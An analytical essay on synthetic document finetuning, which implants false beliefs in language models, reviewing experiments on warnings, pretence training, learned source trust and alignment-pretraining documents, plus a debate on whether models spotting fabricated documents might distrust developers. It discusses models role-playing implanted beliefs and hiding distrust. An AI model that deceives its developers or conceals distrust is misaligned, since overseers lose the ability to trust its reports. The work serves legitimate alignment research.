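Every synthetic document has the warning, so t is always 1 and the gradients for a and b are identical. Training therefore raises both by the same amount. If a starts at −4 and b at 0, the model initially gives the claim a probability of about 2%. For the model to reach 98% on documents with the warning, training has to raise a and b by 4 each. That brings a to 0, so the model gives the claim a probability of 50% when there is no warning.

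Without the warning, the same calculation gives 88% for a more plausible claim, with a starting at 0, and 12% for an absurd one, with a starting at −8. So in this toy model a warning protects mainly against absurd claims, as in the experiment, even though the model has no understanding of what the warning means. Adding ordinary recipes that give 350°F, with no warning, would lower a again, so b would have to account for the claim. The only other text the paper describes in the mixture was general web pages, and few of those would mention the temperature for baking a cake.

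The toy model is probably incomplete, because it treats a warning like any other marker, but the tag DOCTAG, which carries no information about truth, did not weaken belief much. The warning's meaning may therefore have helped reduce belief in egregious claims. A prefix of the same length stating that the document was accurate would be a useful control.

The experiments may also have used too many documents to detect a moderate effect. Most claims took hold by 10,000 documents, and the standard training run used 40,000. If a warning halved what a model learned from each document, 40,000 documents with warnings would have the effect of 20,000 without them, still at least twice what most claims needed. Egregious claims needed more documents, so they would be the first to show a loss. Researchers could look for such an effect by training on 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents with and without the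 warning, then comparing how many documents it takes to reach the same level of belief.

### Models that know about the method

A model might have read about SDF before developers use it on that model. To simulate this, Slocum and colleagues took an Anthropic blog post about the method, removed references to the facts used in their tests, and trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases. They then implanted false facts with SDF. In a second version, they put the blog post in the system prompt of models that already held the implanted beliefs. Neither change reduced the models' belief in the false facts.

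These results are weaker than they look. Models trained only on paraphrases of a universe context answered direct questions well but were much worse at applying the claim to related subjects than models trained on varied documents. Likewise, a model trained on paraphrases of a blog post may be able to describe SDF without connecting it to its own training. Slocum and colleagues do not report whether such models rated the training documents as more synthetic than other models did. The system prompt was added after training, so it could not affect learning and tests only whether explaining the method makes a model doubt a belief it already has.

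Model size provides an indirect test, because larger models probably recognise synthetic text better. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that belief was at least as strong in the larger ones. But larger models tend to learn more from the same amount of fine-tuning data, which could hide a growing tendency to discount synthetic documents. Even the largest of these models came out well before models could reliably identify machine-written prose.

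### Improving the realism and credibility of documents

Slocum and colleagues also tried to make the documents better imitations. They started with poor drafts and had Claude revise one feature at a time. Making the documents more consistent with the universe context strengthened belief substantially, as did making them support the claim more directly. Making them more realistic mattered much less. However, general revision had barely changed the original Llama's ratings of how synthetic the documents looked. If revising for realism worked no better, this experiment can't show how a convincing imitation would affect belief.

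In the most informative comparison, the researchers generated plain explanatory text that supported the claim, with no fictional newspaper, forum or journal around it, and matched its total number of tokens to that of the usual documents. Such text leaves far less room for genre mistakes, but it implanted the claim less well. Imitating genres therefore has some benefit that outweighs any harm from doing it clumsily. That benefit is most likely variety, since a model that encounters a claim in a recipe, a lecture and an equipment manual learns to use it in more situations.

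Citing famous institutions, invented ones or none made no difference to belief. Only the switch to everyday language lowered it, most clearly on a test in which the model sees full true and false universe contexts and judges which is more likely. Those contexts are themselves highly technical, so the drop may partly reflect a poorer match between the training text and the test.

Information about the reliability of sources may have little effect on how a model uses them, even when the sources are in its context window. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to write a summary while ignoring the less reliable of two sources. One was Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times* or Wikipedia, and the other was Reddit. A grading model judged that the Reddit text had influenced between 57% and 87% of the summaries by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3. Unlike a model in training, these models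 were explicitly told to discount a source and could reread it as they wrote.

### Training a model to pretend

In one experiment, Slocum and colleagues prevented implantation across all their categories of claim. They trained the model on conversations, each with a system prompt that contained the whole universe context, described it as false, and instructed the model to pretend it was true. The assistant's replies in these conversations supported the claim. When tested without the system prompt, the model did not believe the claim.

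Neither the conversational format nor the statement that the claim was false can explain this alone, because conversations with only a warning still implanted plausible claims. The researchers also put a summary of the false claims and an instruction to pretend at the top of ordinary synthetic documents. This blocked belief in egregious claims and substantially lowered scores on the test that compares universe contexts, but did not entirely prevent implantation.

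Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend made the model play a role, and that training then changed the part of the model responsible for the role rather than the part it uses to answer truthfully. Similarly, an actor who rehearses a villain's speech gets better at the speech without adopting the villain's opinions. On this account, recognising that a document is false protects a model only if the model also has an alternative to its normal, truthful way of answering and the training text calls for that alternative.

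Future models that recognise SDF documents might treat them as fiction without being instructed to, and learn to continue that fiction without changing their ordinary beliefs. Slocum and colleagues did not observe this.

A simpler explanation is that the system prompt contained the claim, so the model could copy "450°F" from it. The training signal for each token depends on how badly the model predicts it. If the correct token has probability p, the gradient that raises its score is proportional to 1 − p, so a prompt that raises p from 2% to 90% cuts that factor from 0.98 to 0.10. The model may have failed to acquire the belief because it had little left to learn, not because the learning went into a role.

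The longer warning on the synthetic documents is some evidence against this explanation, because it also summarised the claims and the model still learned the plausible ones. But a summary contains less to copy than a full universe context, and text labelled as false may not encourage copying.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also suggests that having the claim in the prompt affects what training achieves. The researchers trained a model to accept facts given in its system prompt, using synthetic documents with the relevant fact in a masked system prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the model abandoned the belief when repeatedly challenged in conversation, whereas beliefs from ordinary SDF held up better. The prompt may not be the only cause of this difference, because the prompted version used 200 to 500 documents per fact and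 the SDF models used 10,000.

The two explanations of the pretence result make different predictions about details that appear in the training conversations but not in the system prompt. A researcher could have every conversation mention that an invented cookery school in Lyon adopted the 450°F standard in 2011, but leave the school out of the prompt. The model would then have to learn this detail because it couldn't copy it from the prompt.

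- If the training changed only a role, the model should know about the school when the researcher restores the instruction to pretend, but not otherwise.
- If the claim failed to take hold because the model could copy it, the model should know about the school with or without the instruction, while its belief about the temperature stays weak.

Another test would keep the universe context in the system prompt but replace the instruction to pretend with a statement that everything in the context is true. If the model still failed to acquire the belief, pretence would not be the cause.

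Ordinary SDF might also teach a role to some extent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers can't assume a model believes an implanted fact, because it may be role-playing or may express the belief only in certain contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple pretence. They told a model without SDF to pretend that a claim was true. It gave the expected answers to open questions, but abandoned the claim much more often when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The same instruction hardly affected the SDF models. This shows that SDF has a more robust effect than an instruction to pretend, although the SDF models could still be playing a role that they maintain under scrutiny.

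### Models can learn which sources to trust

None of these experiments gave the model a reason to treat recognisable documents differently. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) did, and showed that a model can learn during training that some sources are more useful than others, which changes what it later learns from those sources. The main experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and facts about 4,000 famous people.

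1. Replace each person's name with a random alias and write six questions about the person, such as what "xyz" did for a living.
2. Write definitions that link aliases to names, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Begin each with one of two tags, which are random strings of six characters with no prior meaning.
3. In the first stage, train the model on definitions and answered questions together. Definitions with the first tag always agree with the answers. Definitions with the second tag never do, so an alias defined as Socrates might have answers about someone who lived in Britain.
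4. In the second stage, train the model on definitions of new aliases, with no questions. All of these definitions are correct, whichever tag they have.
5. Ask the model questions about the new aliases.

The model answered more accurately about the aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The two groups differed only in the tag, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned in the second. The difference in accuracy was small but consistent over 20 runs with different random tags and aliases. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name.

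The loss on the two kinds of definition was nearly identical throughout, but the model made more use of one kind when answering questions. A developer who watched only the training loss on synthetic documents would therefore not notice if a model had begun to discount them.

The effect depended on how well the tags predicted reliability. When each tag was right half the time, the model ignored the tags. When they were right 95% of the time, it relied more on the tags than on whether a particular definition agreed with the answers. The effect became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters and grew with size. It also appeared in a small model trained from scratch and in an image classifier, so it doesn't require pretraining on language.

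When the researchers asked for names directly, the model unexpectedly did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They have no explanation for this, although training on everything in a single stage gave the expected order. With a new tag as the baseline, the main experiment is better evidence that the model gave less weight to the unreliable tag than that it gave extra weight to the reliable one.

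### How a tag can change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues think that the way gradients line up may explain part of the effect. A training step on a definition changes all of the model's weights slightly, and so also changes its loss on related questions. For a small step of size η, the change is approximately

ΔL_question ≈ −η ∇L_question · ∇L_definition.

If the gradient for a definition points in a similar direction to the gradient for its matching question, a step that improves the model's prediction of the definition also improves its answer, whereas if the two are perpendicular, the model can learn to reproduce the definition without getting better at answering. During the first stage, the researchers measured these gradients for definitions the model had not yet trained on and found that they were more closely aligned when the definition had the reliable tag.

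The first stage of training leaves the weights in a state where learning from one kind of text spreads to related answers more readily than learning from another. This mechanism doesn't require the model to classify a source as untrustworthy. Training in larger batches weakened the effect, as theory predicts, but also made the model worse overall, so the evidence for this explanation is incomplete.

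A probe trained on the model's activations while it answered could not predict which tag an alias's definition had, or even whether the alias had a definition. The model is therefore unlikely to store both kinds of definition and use the tag to retrieve only the reliable kind when it answers. A model might similarly learn less from documents it recognised as synthetic without storing which ones they were.

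### Why the two sets of results differ

The most important difference is that the tags affected how well the model did in training. It had to answer thousands of questions, and its answers were worse when it used definitions with the wrong tag. In SDF, nothing in the documents contradicts the claims. Web pages might occasionally contradict them, but nothing links those contradictions to a warning or a fictional institute. In the terms of the toy calculation, the first stage of the tag experiment supplies the examples that teach a model to separate a from b.

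Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that resembles the warnings more closely. They skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not", which the model had already learned in pretraining. When asked for names, the model made more use of the "is" statements than of the "is not" statements. But the "is" statements gave no advantage on questions about attributes, such as the country where a person lived. An explicit denial had a limited effect when nothing in the fine-tuning data rewarded the model for acting on it.

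The experiments also differ in design. The tag experiment mixes reliable and unreliable sources in one training run. In the credibility experiment by Slocum and colleagues, every document in a run has received the same treatment, so a model that gave more weight to famous institutions would have no documents of lower credibility on the subject to give less weight to. A model trained on 40,000 documents about one claim may also learn the claim even if it discounts them, whereas the tag experiment gives it only one definition for each alias.

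Pretraining might already have taught models which features go with reliable text. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the contents of a Wikipedia article help a model predict many other texts, while those of a post on 4chan, an anonymous forum, usually don't. In a July 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov adds that text only needs to seem useful, by sharing features with text that was useful before.

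A model that recognises synthetic text would not necessarily discount it. Much of the machine-written text on the web is accurate and clearly organised, and it may agree with other sources more often than forum posts do. A model that had learned to associate those features with reliability might learn more from a tidy synthetic document than from a messy real one. Genre cues would lead a model to discount a document only if the same cues had accompanied unreliable claims earlier in training. Developers could create that association by accident if they repeatedly used SDF to implant falsehoods in the same model and then trained it on the corrections.

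A direct test would apply the two-stage design to documents. In the first stage, a model would train on real and synthetic news reports about many small invented matters, along with questions whose answers agreed with the real reports and contradicted the synthetic ones. People would have to write the "real" reports for the experiment, since the matters are invented. In the second stage, the model would train on new reports of both kinds that were equally accurate. If it learned less from the synthetic ones, it would have used their style as earlier models used the random tags. A second model, whose first stage linked accuracy to synthetic reports, should learn less from the real ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they used only toy datasets, and they call for work on the kind of data that developers use.

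### Synthetic documents about AI

Most of these experiments concern isolated facts. Developers also use synthetic documents to influence how a model behaves, and recognition might matter more there. Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that included about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs behave well. On questions with a good and a bad option, the share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had generated no matching documents, it fell from 40% to 6%. The models learned from the documents even though these were often crude imitations of their genres.

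OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on some of the same documents after its ordinary pretraining, and trained another on the versions in which AIs behave badly. The two models differed in the expected direction on Tice and colleagues' questions, but only slightly. They showed no consistent difference on more realistic chats and tasks with tools.

Neither study varied how recognisable the documents were, so neither can show whether recognition affected the results. Recognition does not obviously explain the fading in OpenAI's experiment. If the models had dismissed the documents as fake, they should have behaved like the model that never trained on them, but both did at least as well as that model on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that documents about good and bad conduct alike may have made alignment more salient.

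*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a post from June 2026, argues that such documents could eventually make models distrust their developers, though it presents the argument as speculative. It notes that language models wrote these stories and articles, and that nothing else in the training data refers to them. Models are good at inferring who wrote a text, so capable ones should recognise the documents as fabricated. The post cites the work on implicit meta-learning as a reason to expect models to learn differently from real and fabricated documents.

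The rest of the argument concerns the character a model forms later in training. In a familiar plot, used in *The Matrix* and other stories, someone discovers that the world they grew up in was invented and rebels against its creators. A model that noticed many artificial documents about AI, and had learned from real discussions that developers worry about controlling AI, might see itself in that role. The author thinks such a model would be prone to deception and recommends training on honest material instead, giving Claude's constitution as an example because it sets out principles without misrepresenting the world.

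### Whether a model would learn less or grow suspicious

One commenter replied that the evidence on implicit meta-learning was out of date, because Slocum and colleagues had found that source reliability made almost no difference. The post's author answered that the experiments differed greatly in scale, with about 11 billion synthetic tokens in Tice and colleagues' dataset, 20 million in an SDF run, and perhaps 2 million in the tag experiments. The author also noted that SDF works less well for claims that contradict basic facts about the world, and argued that more synthetic documents might fall into that category as models improve.

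The difference in scale doesn't clearly favour either side. The 11 billion tokens include both the good and the bad versions of the documents, and each model trained on only about half of them, which is still about 275 times as much text as in an SDF run. However, this text was only 1% of the training mixture, compared with about half in SDF, and it covered 2,671 scenarios, with about 2 million tokens for each. A model would have more synthetic text to notice in total, but less about any one subject, and it would be mixed with much more other text.

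Slocum and colleagues found that 2025 models did not learn much less from documents with less credible sources, which is evidence against one part of the argument. Their results are weaker evidence against the rest, because they did not test whether training on fabricated documents made a model suspicious of its developers. A model might absorb a document's contents and also acquire that suspicion.

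The commenter also objected that nobody has evidence of such resentment. If resentment is possible, the commenter argued, a model with no particular character before post-training seems more likely to resent that training than a model with good initial values is to resent the documents that taught it those values. The author conceded that the evidence for the post's claim was weak, but replied that a suspicious character formed in pretraining might persist through later training, as the good behaviour in Tice and colleagues' models did. The persistence of good behaviour is well supported, at least for small models. After the same post-training, and with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

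### What a model would have to remember

Another commenter questioned whether a model would resent the documents, since it has little awareness of its own situation while it is learning to predict text. It would have to either develop that awareness unusually early or recall the documents in detail later. By then it would have trained on synthetic text for many purposes, and would have no obvious reason to single out the stories about AI. The commenter also doubted that a model would expect natural training data, since cost, quality and availability always influence what developers collect.

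The author answered that detailed recall may not be necessary. Real and synthetic documents might leave different traces during pretraining, and the character that emerges in post-training could draw on those traces. The author also distinguishes synthetic exercises that improve a model's abilities from synthetic documents that appear to describe the world, because only the documents affect the model's beliefs about what is real.

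Some of the earlier findings suggest this is possible but unlikely in current models. *Fresh in memory* found that activations encoded when a model had learned about a subject, but that the timing of individual training examples was much harder to recover. Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, think about implanted claims for up to 1,200 tokens and told it to question the reliability of its knowledge. More reasoning did not consistently weaken the beliefs, and the model reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. The researchers note that developers may not have trained models to question their beliefs in this way, but may do so in future.

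### Telling the model what the documents are for

Both commenters favoured telling the model that the documents are synthetic and why developers use them. The author agreed that this would take little effort and be worth doing. It would remove the deception that the argument for resentment depends on. The first commenter also doubted that it would make the documents less effective.

The experiments with warnings give some support to that view. If documents labelled as deliberate falsehoods can still implant plausible claims, documents honestly labelled as illustrations of good conduct should have some effect too. But the experiments measured beliefs about facts, and conduct may respond differently. The pretence experiment is a reason to word the label carefully. A label such as "play the part of the AI in this story" might teach the model a role that it drops when the label is absent, whereas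 a label explaining that the story shows how its developers hope it will behave includes no instruction to play a role.

Tice and colleagues found that most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only near the end of pretraining, so testing these labels would not require training a model from scratch. Researchers could continue training copies of one model on the same stories, with either no label, an honest explanation, or an instruction to play a part. They could then test each copy's behaviour without the label and ask what it thought of how its developers had trained it. The answers would be the first direct evidence on whether recognising such documents makes a model trust its developers less, though a model that had learned to hide its distrust might not answer honestly.
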